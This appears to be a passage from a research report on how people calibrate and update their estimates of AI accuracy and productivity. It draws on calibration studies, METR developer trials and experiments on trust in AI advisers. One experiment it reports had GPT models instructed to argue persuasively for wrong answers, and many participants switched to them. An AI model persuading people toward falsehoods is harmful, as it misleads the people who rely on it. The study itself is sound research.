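All three reviews depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company could have blocked the October review, although it removed nothing, and it could redact private information from the November one. It has since said it will give six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Mother Jones notes that this access remains at the company's discretion and that reviewers with it are far less independent than bank examiners. METR did publish serious criticisms under these conditions, but outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer with a legal right to the evidence would have found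 more.

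## How does outcome feedback change estimates of AI systems?

People can check many everyday estimates of AI against outcomes, such as whether its code runs or how it scores on a benchmark, but nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk this way. Whether people's next estimates are better depends partly on what they learn from the outcome.

Suppose Lena asks a chatbot 50 questions about tax and is 90% sure that each answer is right. An accountant gives her outcome feedback if he tells her that a particular answer was wrong, and calibration feedback if he tells her that 35 of the 50 were right. From the calibration feedback, she learns that answers she was 90% sure of were right only 70% of the time, but not which ones were wrong. She could also have worked out the 70% from outcome feedback on all 50 answers, but only if she had recorded the outcomes and her confidence.

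### Training on ordinary questions

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions. After each session, they told each person in detail how well their confidence matched their accuracy, but never gave the correct answer to any question. Almost all of the improvement in calibration came after the first round of feedback, and a second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

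Such a sudden improvement suggests that people had learned to state lower numbers rather than to judge individual answers better. A follow-up study supports this interpretation. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 500 two-option questions to 15 of the people they had trained, three months to a year after the training, and compared them with 12 untrained people and eight experts, who were psychologists and research assistants familiar with the research on overconfidence. The last column of the table shows how many points each group's confidence rose for every 20-point rise in accuracy between the hard and the easy questions. Ideally, confidence would also rise by 20 points.

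| Group | Correct answers | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Rise in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 68% | 74% | +6 points | 7 points |
| Trained | 68% | 65% | −3 points | 6 points |
| Experts | 75% | 68% | −7 points | 12 points |

Untrained people said they were completely certain of 22% of their answers, and 15% of those answers were wrong. Trained people claimed certainty less than half as often and were wrong 4% of the time when they did. But they were no better than untrained people at noticing which questions were hard. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff acknowledge that the trained group may have been lucky that their test was about as hard as the ones they had trained on. The eight experts had read that people are overconfident, and they overcorrected so much that all of them were underconfident.

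The same thing could happen with AI. If Lena learns from one chatbot to be 20 points less sure, and then switches to a model that really does get 90% of her questions right, her new habit will make her underestimate it by 20 points.

Feedback and training have also helped people who forecast real events, though usually not by much. Benson and Önkal, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, asked people for 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Calibration feedback improved their calibration and made them less likely to give probabilities that were too high. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, less than half an hour of training modestly reduced overconfidence among 153 business students, who made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in *Developing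 expert political judgment* (2016) that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in geopolitical tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. The untrained forecasters could also see how the questions turned out, so this improvement was in addition to whatever forecasters learned from outcomes.

Weather forecasters provide the best evidence for outcome feedback. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, found that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities. But these forecasters are trained professionals with good data, so quick daily feedback can't fully explain their reliability.

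In theory, outcomes should strongly affect estimates of AI. Suppose Ben thinks a new model is equally likely to be 90% accurate or 50% accurate. If he never sees a result, he should give every answer a 70% chance of being right. Yet he knows he will be badly calibrated, because the model will almost certainly get about 90 or about 50 of the next 100 answers right, not 70. If he instead learns that nine of the first ten answers were right, he should be 98% sure that the model is 90% accurate and give the next answer an 89% chance of being right.

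*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) proves a general version of this. A perfectly rational person who sees every earlier outcome always expects to be well calibrated. Without outcomes, she can expect this only if she regards the events as independent. Answers from a single model aren't independent in this sense, because they all depend on how good the model is.

### How far should an estimate move?

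Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, provides a simple way to update an estimate of a model's accuracy when that accuracy is constant. Say Lena believes that a new chatbot is 80% accurate, about as firmly as if she had seen it get eight out of ten questions right. She then sees five answers, of which only the third is right. Adding these to the imaginary ten gives nine right out of 15, so her new estimate should be 60%.

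| Answer | Running total | Ideal estimate | Estimate at half speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 8 of 10 | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong | 8 of 11 | 73% | 76% |
| Wrong | 8 of 12 | 67% | 73% |
| Right | 9 of 13 | 69% | 75% |
| Wrong | 9 of 14 | 64% | 72% |
| Wrong | 9 of 15 | 60% | 70% |

The order of the answers doesn't affect her final estimate, but the strength of her first belief does. If that belief had been worth 100 observations, she should have moved only to 77%, but if it had been worth two, she should have dropped to 37%. So we can't tell whether someone has reacted too little to an AI's errors without knowing how sure they were beforehand.

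*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how feedback changed people's estimates of an AI and their decisions to delegate to it. The 240 American participants worked with one AI assistant on three tasks, in random order: finding grammar errors, planning a day trip and answering questions about pictures. The assistant was actually a script that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

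To find out how firm people's starting beliefs were, the researchers asked what their estimates would be if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 80% and would move to 82% after a right answer or 73% after a wrong one has a belief as firm as one based on about ten observations.

Participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as an ideal learner would have (last column of the table). For the first answer in each task, the ideal change is the one people had said they would make, so part of the finding is that people reacted less than they had predicted. There were signs of this in the surveys on epidemic risk too.

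"Half" is a rough figure. Many replies to the hypothetical questions were nonsensical or otherwise unusable, and the strictest analysis kept only 3,430 updates from the 7,200 rounds. A looser analysis, which kept 5,670, gave almost the same result. But the usable replies were surely noisy, and noise in the benchmark can make even ideal learners look slow. The experiment by Anthis and colleagues gives some support to the finding that people update too little, because people in it also reacted too little to the drawing tool's errors.

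Even an ideal learner takes time to correct a wrong estimate. If she starts out believing that an AI is 80% accurate, gives that belief as much weight as ten observations, and then sees the AI answer three of ten grammar questions correctly, she should estimate its accuracy on grammar at 55%. Although she has updated correctly, her estimate is still 25 points too high if the AI's true accuracy is 30%.

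### From one task to another

Participants also carried their impressions of the AI from task to task. If one person finished a task believing the AI was 80% accurate and another finished it believing 40%, the first person's estimate at the start of the next task was about 12 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this a mistake because they think a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task.

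That standard is too strict. The assistant was the same each time, and scores on different AI benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so a real chatbot's success at one task is some evidence that it will succeed at another. In this experiment that evidence was misleading, because the researchers had made the AI bad at grammar and good with pictures.

Personality may also explain some of the link between tasks, since trusting people gave the AI higher estimates before they had seen it do anything. But personality can't explain all of it, because the task order was random and the AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted people's starting belief on the next when the researchers left the earlier belief out of the analysis.

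### A model that is always wrong

Participants in that experiment always learned the correct answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues tested what happens when people don't always learn it.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth). The researchers had told the AI which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

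| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | AI had been always right | Half right | Always wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (123 students) | One the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | One the person was sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | One the person was sure about and had right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
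| 4 (140 adults) | One the person was sure about, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

The AI's record made a large difference when people received feedback, but no detectable difference when they didn't. Experiment 3 is the best evidence for this because the researchers randomly assigned people to feedback or no feedback, whereas Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times. Without feedback in Experiment 3, the always-wrong model did slightly better than the always-right one, by 48% to 38%, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

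Without feedback, participants had very little evidence for judging the AI, so the results are less alarming than they look. Each person had confidently answered two of the first four questions they discussed correctly and two incorrectly, so an always-right AI and an always-wrong AI each agreed with two of their answers and disputed two. In ordinary life, people would probably notice that an AI was unreliable if it kept disputing things they know well.

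The only remaining clue was the quality of the arguments, and people noticed it. In the early conversations of Experiment 2, the always-right AI persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, while the always-wrong AI persuaded 53%. But by the fifth question, people who had resisted the always-wrong AI's arguments were as easy to persuade as everyone else. They seem to have rejected particular answers without concluding that the AI was a bad adviser.

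Lena's numbers help to show which of these reactions were unreasonable. Suppose she thinks the AI is 80% accurate, with a belief worth ten observations, and gives her own answer a 60% chance of being right. If the AI disagrees and its errors are unrelated to hers, that chance falls to 27%, so she should switch, as about nine in ten people did in Experiment 2. If she has seen the AI fail four times out of four, she should think it is 57% accurate, and her own answer has a 53% chance of being right when the AI disagrees. Switching is then almost as good as keeping her answer, and 61% of people in Experiment 1 switched.

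This is a generous reading of the 61%, however. An adviser who guesses on two-option questions gets four in a row wrong only one time in 16. After four straight errors, Lena should consider that the AI may be misleading her. If it is, she should keep her own answer.

Experiment 3 doesn't fit very well with the paper's conclusion that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. Feedback lowered the share of people who followed the always-wrong model from 48% to 21% and raised the share who followed the always-right model from 38% to 67%, so lost and gained trust contributed about equally to the gap between the two models. In the other experiments, so many people followed the AI from the start that there was little room for a gain.

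Feedback also taught people about their own accuracy. Those who received it learned that two of the four answers they had been most sure about were wrong, which gave them good reason to listen to an AI that had got all four right. In Experiment 3, the researchers then made that AI answer the fifth question wrong, and two thirds of these participants gave up a correct answer.

### Human advisers

In Experiment 4, some people discussed the questions with another participant instead of an AI. Over all five conversations, people who talked to the AI ended up with its answer 83% of the time, while those who talked to a human adviser ended up with the adviser's answer 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. In first conversations where the person and the adviser disagreed, the AI persuaded 83% of people and the human advisers 50%.

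People followed advisers with better records more often, but only when the adviser was an AI. On the fifth question, 90% of people followed an AI that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants weren't told whether their adviser was an AI or a person, because the instructions mentioned only "an advisor". Nearly everyone who had the AI guessed correctly, while those with a human adviser were split almost evenly. Their guesses made no clear difference to whether they were persuaded, so this result doesn't clearly show a preference for machines over people.

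The content of the advisers' messages is a more likely explanation. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend an assigned answer, and about half the time they had chosen the other answer themselves. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for the truth, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One claimed that the helium in a balloon makes it defy gravity. Someone who reads that and then learns that the adviser's answer was correct may well attribute it to luck. The experiment compares AI with strangers who knew little about the subject, and participants might have given a physics teacher more credit for being right.

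The AI's arguments also made a large difference in Experiment 3, where some people received only a one-line hint giving the AI's answer. Overall, 17% of them switched on the fifth question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Among people who received hints and feedback, 25% followed the hint when the earlier hints had all been right, and 6% did when they had all been wrong.

### When people abandon the better forecaster

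Older research found almost the opposite problem. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose whether to stake their earnings on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary of this research, a few visible errors can reduce trust by more than Bayes' rule justifies.

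Two differences may explain why people are too slow to learn from a chatbot's errors but too quick to penalize an algorithm for its errors. First, a numerical forecast is nearly always off by some amount, so even an excellent algorithm seems to fail repeatedly, whereas an answer to a two-option question is often simply right. Second, Jones and colleagues' AI could argue for its answer each time, while a forecasting formula just gives a number. The bare hints were more like a formula's output, and people followed them much less. No experiment described here varied all these factors at once, so these explanations are partly guesswork.

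The two findings also concern different things, since Biswas and colleagues compared people's stated estimates with an ideal, while Dietvorst and colleagues mainly looked at whether people chose to use an algorithm. People's estimates can improve while their choices get worse. Suppose an algorithm is right 70% of the time and Ben alone is right 60% of the time. He first believes the algorithm is 95% accurate, then sees some errors and lowers his estimate to 75%. His new estimate is much closer to the truth and still favours the algorithm. But if he stops using it because he had expected it to be nearly perfect, his accuracy falls from 70% to 60%. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' study with city photos, people who had learned that the AI was overconfident also rejected more of its correct advice.

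Whether feedback corrects or overcorrects therefore depends on how people use it as well as on how much they learn from it. A user who learns that an AI is 70% accurate needs to compare that with her own accuracy, or with that of whatever else she could use, and feedback on the AI alone doesn't give her that second number. Feedback can also do harm if people apply it where it no longer holds, as when the biology forecasters moved their predictions for newer models almost all the way to one trial's result for older ones.

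### Saying one thing and doing another

In both recent experiments, people's reliance on AI only loosely matched their opinion of it. After feedback in Experiment 1, people rated the always-wrong AI's reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the always-right one, yet 61% had just taken the always-wrong AI's advice. In Experiment 2, without feedback, people rated the always-right AI as having made fewer errors (3.0 versus 4.0 on a similar scale), although they had followed both equally often.

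These ratings aren't probabilities, so they can't be scored for calibration. People also gave them at the end, when they had more reason to look back over all five conversations than they did in the middle of an argument. But the ratings suggest that measuring reliance alone would miss some of what people had learned, and that relying on a survey alone would overstate how much that learning protected them.

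Biswas and colleagues asked for probabilities, which allows a closer comparison. They estimate that a 20-point rise in someone's confidence in the AI would move her from letting it answer half the time to letting it answer about 59% of the time. Her confidence in herself has nearly as strong an effect in the other direction. People who cared only about getting the most answers right would have let the AI answer whenever they rated it above themselves, so their choices would have depended much more strongly on their beliefs.

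If a 20-point change in belief shifts behavior by nine points, and people revise their beliefs half as fast as they should, an accurate report of an AI's errors may change their behavior too little to make them much safer.

### Feedback on ranges

Neither of these experiments asked people for ranges, so they can't show whether feedback makes people less overprecise about AI. Feedback might correct people's best guesses but leave their ranges as narrow as before. For example, an evaluator who predicts that a model will solve 52 to 68 tasks, and then sees it solve 75, could predict 67 to 83 for a similar model. Her new range would be centered on the result but no wider than the range that missed it.

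A forecaster can use calibration feedback to correct the width of her ranges. If only half of her 90% ranges have contained the true value, and her errors follow a bell curve around her best guesses, her ranges need to be about 2.4 times as wide. She would need a few dozen results to estimate that factor with any precision, and they shouldn't all depend on the same new model.

Alpert and Raiffa's students estimated ranges for ordinary quantities more accurately after one round of feedback, but their ranges were still far too narrow. For AI, the closest thing to such a test is the second year of the benchmark forecasts that Steinhardt studied. But those forecasts had no comparison group that hadn't seen the first year's results, and two questions are too few to show whether any improvement came from learning or luck.

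## Why does using AI often fail to correct estimates of it?

People who use AI at work see its results every day. METR tested whether this experience helps software developers judge how much AI helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Between February and June 2025, the researchers paid the developers $150 an hour to continue their normal work on those projects.

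Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A random draw then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 136 tasks with access to AI and 110 without, at about two hours per task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
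| --- | --- |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| 34 economics experts' forecast | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| **Measured result** | **19% more (95% range: 2% to 39% more)** |

The developers' forecast was off by 43 percentage points, and by the end of the trial their estimate had moved only four points in the right direction. Their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew fairly well which tasks would be long, but they misjudged how AI affected those times.

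The developers were also free to ignore the AI, so one who cared only about speed and knew when AI would help should hardly have lost any time. Becker and colleagues therefore list over-optimism as one of five likely causes of the slowdown. Another is that the AI was unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

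The study included only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. They all knew their code very well, which meant the AI could help them less than it might have on a new or unfamiliar project.

### A second trial with better tools

In August 2025, METR began another experiment using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers (95% range: 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (95% range: 15% less to 9% more). For the returning developers, chance alone would produce a change this large from the first trial only about 2% of the time. But these developers weren't a random sample of the original 16, and they chose which tasks to submit.

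Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Others refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Leaving out such tasks probably makes the measured time saving too small. But the 20 hours is a guess, and it went untested because the developer held those tasks back.

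*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates an overall speed-up of about 6% from the data. Filling in the missing tasks and developers with deliberately generous assumptions raises the estimate to about 20%.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments with fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would prevent developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

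The 2025 slowdown is therefore weak evidence of how much time current models save. It is still the best evidence on whether people notice how AI changes their speed, because METR knows of no other study that compared people's estimates with a field measurement of the same quantity for the same people.

### The missing comparison

A developer who finishes a task with AI in two hours doesn't learn how long it would have taken without AI, so she has to guess that time to estimate how much she saved. More experience with AI gives her more tasks, but she still has to make this guess for each one.

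The developers in the trial did some tasks without AI, but the tasks differed too much for an easy comparison. Suppose that two thirds of a developer's task times are within a factor of two of her typical time. If AI makes her tasks take 19% longer, and she does eight or nine with it and seven without, there is a 31% chance that her average time will be shorter with AI. To tell a 19% slowdown from a 20% saving with any reliability, she would need to do about 50 tasks with AI and 50 without, and choose at random which ones to use it for.

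The developers may not have noticed the slowdown because easier work can feel faster, but this is a guess. Nate Rush, who helped run the trial, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study didn't fully address the gap between perceived and measured speed. Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. Some said working this way took less effort.

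Scientists who report time savings face the same problem. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) reports that 637 American and British scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Suppose one of them spends ten hours a week on work with AI and thinks it would have taken 17 without it. If it would actually have taken 13, she saves three hours, not seven. By overestimating the time without AI by about 30%, she reports more than twice her actual saving.

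People might also count time saved on work that they wouldn't have done without AI. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive chart of her data in one hour instead of ten may report saving nine hours, even if the chart was barely worth an hour to her.

METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had affected the speed and value of their work. The median worker reported a threefold gain in speed, but the median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Two of the value questions should have produced roughly equivalent answers but didn't, which suggests that people were working out their answers on the spot. Seven workers claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more of the questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

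The workers also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. That is equivalent to doing the same work in 23% less time, which is about what the developers in the first trial believed while AI was slowing them down. The workers were different people doing different work, so some of them may really have gained that much. But after another year of use, they still remembered the early tools as helpful.

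### Twelve times as productive?

The largest reported gains come from staff at the AI company Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those with access to its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure from a few months earlier. METR estimated that the company's progress had only about doubled in speed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these staff polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

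Both figures could still be roughly right. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 12 times as fast, she works only about 1.8 times as fast overall, because the other half of her job takes as long as before. Some staff may have been thinking of the tasks they give to AI rather than their whole job. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, even an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, taken literally, would mean that AI was as useful as giving every employee four hours for each hour they now have, for meetings and thinking as well as for coding. The post describes this as very unlikely.

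Counting output avoids asking people how long the work would have taken, but it requires other assumptions. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that researchers' effective output has more than doubled if each line is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. In the 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work and still took longer, so code output can rise while the work slows down.

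### Errors that go unnoticed

The missing comparison was enough to mislead developers whose projects review code carefully before accepting it. Many other users can't even tell whether the AI's work is correct. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted about half of the wrong answers to exam problems.

Suppose a chatbot gets 80% of a user's questions right. She checks half of the answers thoroughly and assumes the rest are correct. Out of 100 answers, she finds 10 of the 20 errors and concludes that the chatbot is 90% accurate. If this encourages her to check only a quarter of the next 100, she will find about five errors and raise her estimate to 95%.

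She could avoid this mistake by dividing the errors she found by the number of answers she checked, which gives the correct error rate of 20%. That doesn't work for errors she can't recognize even when she looks. If she misses half of all errors this way, checking 1,000 answers will leave her almost certain that the accuracy is between 88% and 92%. Checking more answers would narrow that range without moving it closer to the true accuracy of 80%. If she also mistakes some right answers for wrong ones, those mistakes offset some of the errors she misses, and she could even underestimate the chatbot.

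A user's own decision sometimes determines whether she finds out if the AI was right. If an AI flags a patient's lump as suspicious and the doctor overrules it and orders no biopsy, she may never learn which of them was right. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a theoretical analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan showing that people who supervise a machine may, for this kind of reason, never learn whether it is better than they are.

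Qi and Wang use a mathematical model to study the effects such mistaken beliefs can have. In the model, a worker has limited time and decides how much effort to put into each project. As the AI improves, she should spend less time on each project and take on more of them. If she overrates the AI, she puts too little effort into each project, and over some range a more capable AI reduces the total value of what they produce together. If she underrates it, better AI still helps, but less than it could. These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of real workers.

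### Blaming the wrong cause

People can also see that something went wrong but draw the wrong lesson, especially if the result comes long after the decisions that led to it. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this with 26 video game players, who each played six short naval battles. Once a minute, players decided how many of their five aircraft to send to defend their own ship and how many to attack the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended a number for defence and another a number for attack.

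The timing of the defence affected scores most. Players who sent defenders late and gradually tended to score higher, but the defence adviser recommended sending several at once as soon as enemies appeared. The timing of the attack had less effect, yet after a bad game players often changed that and kept the same defence. They switched from attacking early, as the attack adviser usually recommended, to attacking late.

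Parakh and Feigh suggest that players blamed their losses on having too few aircraft in reserve. That is plausible, but the study had no group that received immediate feedback, so it can't show that the delay in feedback caused the mistake. The final screen also displayed every negative score as zero, so it didn't distinguish a narrow defeat from a heavy one, though players could follow the score during the battle.

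In software development, the consequences of a bad decision can appear weeks later and fall on someone else. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data on 22,000 developers from the company Faros AI. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. Writing more code would lead to more bugs per developer, but it can't explain the rise in incidents per change. A developer who saves time with AI may never connect it with a failure that a colleague later has to repair.

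### Lessons that expire

Even a correct lesson about AI can soon become outdated. By early 2026, the workers in METR's survey had been programming with AI for an average of 19 months, but with agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own, for only seven. Most of their experience was therefore with a different kind of tool.

Suppose someone uses a chatbot for six months while it is 70% accurate, and then uses a new version that is 90% accurate for three months. If she gives all her experience equal weight, she will estimate its accuracy at about 77%, which is 13 points too low. She could ignore her experience with the old version, but then she would have few answers to judge from at first. After 20 answers from the new version, her estimate would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

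People who give up on AI have a worse problem, because they stop collecting evidence about it. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2024, saw it make a silly mistake and never went back may still be judging AI by that mistake. People who use AI for everything see every new version, but they lose track of how long the work would take without it.

Professional evaluators' expectations can lag too. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected AI to speed up Anthropic's progress substantially. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, but METR's estimate was about 2 times. The slowdown in the 2025 trial may have contributed to these low expectations, though nobody has shown that it did.

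### Judging your own work with AI

AI can also distort people's sense of their own performance. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues asked 246 people to use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. On average, they scored three points higher than a reference group that had worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by four points. A second study with 452 people had similar results.

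People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately, but this correlation doesn't show that learning about AI makes people worse judges. The comparison with a reference group also doesn't establish that AI caused the overestimation, since people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tests anyway. The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most on this kind of test, but with AI they did not. This may be because relying on the same AI makes people's scores and confidence more alike.

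Technical knowledge didn't help in the developer trial either, where machine learning experts overestimated the benefit of AI about as much as economists did. In METR's survey, more experienced users of AI tools reported larger gains, which could mean they use the tools better or overrate them more.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR weakly favors the explanation that this made their estimates more accurate. It also considers that they may have overcorrected or may do different work. The survey didn't measure how much AI actually speeds up the staff's work, which would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

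## Do prompts to reflect improve estimates?

Developers can use AI every day and still misjudge how much time it saves them, because they never see how long the same task would have taken without it. A reflection prompt is an instruction to think again before settling on an estimate. It doesn't require that comparison, and although it can only draw on what people already know, they may know things they haven't taken into account. Psychologists tested several kinds of prompt on ordinary questions before researchers tried them on people working with AI.

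### Listing reasons you may be wrong

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are overconfident because they look mainly for evidence that supports the answer they already favour. In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten two-option questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, in the usual way. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer and rated the strength of each reason, which took about three minutes per question.

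Overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, but only 2.3 points of that drop came from people being less confident. The other 4 points came from people getting more questions right, which could have been luck.

In the second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote only one or two reasons. The last two columns give the reliability part of the Brier score, where lower is better.

| Reasons requested | People | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence with reasons | Reliability before | Reliability with reasons |
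| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One for the chosen answer | 66 | 9.8 points | 9.4 points | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| One against it | 55 | 7.4 points | 5.2 points | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| One of each | 68 | 6.7 points | 5.7 points | 0.012 | 0.006 |

In Koriat and colleagues' study, reliability improved by 0.006 both in the group that wrote only contrary reasons and in the group that wrote one contrary and one supporting reason. They concluded that only contrary reasons help, because only the first group's improvement was statistically significant. But since the two improvements were the same size, the table doesn't show that adding a supporting reason cancels the benefit. Another 44 people wrote a reason for each answer before choosing one, and their calibration didn't improve, which is better evidence that it does.

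People also had trouble finding contrary reasons. The researchers excluded 11 people from the second group for writing only or mostly supporting reasons.

People may have made little use of the contrary reasons they found. In the first experiment, their confidence in an answer correlated at 0.66 with the strength of their first reason for it, but at about zero with the strength of their first reason against it. Writing down objections seems to have made people slightly less sure of all their answers, regardless of how good the objections were. *Categorical Confidence* (1983), a report from the institute where Lichtenstein and Fischhoff worked, raises the possibility that contrary reasons and feedback both simply hinted to people which way to adjust their estimates. In that case, the same prompt would also lower the confidence of people who weren't overconfident.

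Koriat and colleagues compared their result with Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's calibration training. On questions of similar difficulty, 12 people who received calibration feedback went from 6.3 points of overconfidence to 2.0. Listing reasons and receiving feedback each removed about two thirds of the overconfidence, although these were separate experiments with few people. Feedback has a practical advantage because the trained people were still less confident months later without further help, whereas someone who lists reasons has to spend three minutes on every new question.

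The technique may also work less well for real forecasts. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), listing reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case didn't improve lawyers' calibration. Lawyers' forecasts are more like predictions about future AI models than quiz answers are, because nobody can know the outcome yet.

### Guessing twice

A second guess is meant to improve the estimate, not the person's confidence in it. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) had 101 students in Basel estimate the dates of 40 historical events. Half then assumed that each first guess was wrong, thought about why, decided whether it was too early or too late, and guessed again. The other half just guessed again. The researchers averaged each person's two guesses.

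Averaging two guesses helps most when they fall on opposite sides of the truth. If a model solves 75 tasks and an evaluator guesses 60 and then 84, her average of 72 is off by only 3. If she guesses 60 and then 70, her average of 65 is better than her first guess but worse than her second. If she guesses 60 and then 50, her average of 55 is worse than her first guess.

Averaging their two guesses reduced the typical error by 4.1% for students who reflected before guessing again, compared with 0.3% for those who just guessed again. Averaging with another student's guess would have reduced it by 7.1%. The second guess fell on the opposite side of the truth from the first 13.6% of the time with reflection and 7.9% of the time without it. Of the 50 students who reflected, 12 became less accurate.

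White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, disputed the advantage of reflecting. People who guessed again without reflecting gave the same date 20% of the time, compared with 1% for those who had reflected. Herzog and Hertwig had measured each person's gain by the median change over all 40 questions, and repeated answers pull a median towards zero. If someone repeats 8 answers, improves 18 and worsens 14, her median change is zero, even though most of the answers she changed got better. White and Antonakis found no difference between the groups when they used a measure that repeated answers didn't affect.

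Herzog and Hertwig (2013) replied in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*. They accepted that the advantage depends on how one measures accuracy, but argued that people's reluctance to change an answer is a real obstacle that the instructions are meant to overcome. That is a fair defence of their measure, but an advantage that disappears with another reasonable measure is weak evidence that the instructions help. Both sides agree that averaging two guesses helps somewhat. Waiting may also help, since other researchers found larger gains when people guessed again three weeks later.

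In forecasts of AI, both guesses would often err in the same direction. Most forecasters in 2021 and 2022 greatly underestimated how well AI would score on tests, and a second guess based on the same knowledge would probably have been too low too. Averaging the two would then have helped only if the second guess was higher than the first.

### Spreading probability over every outcome

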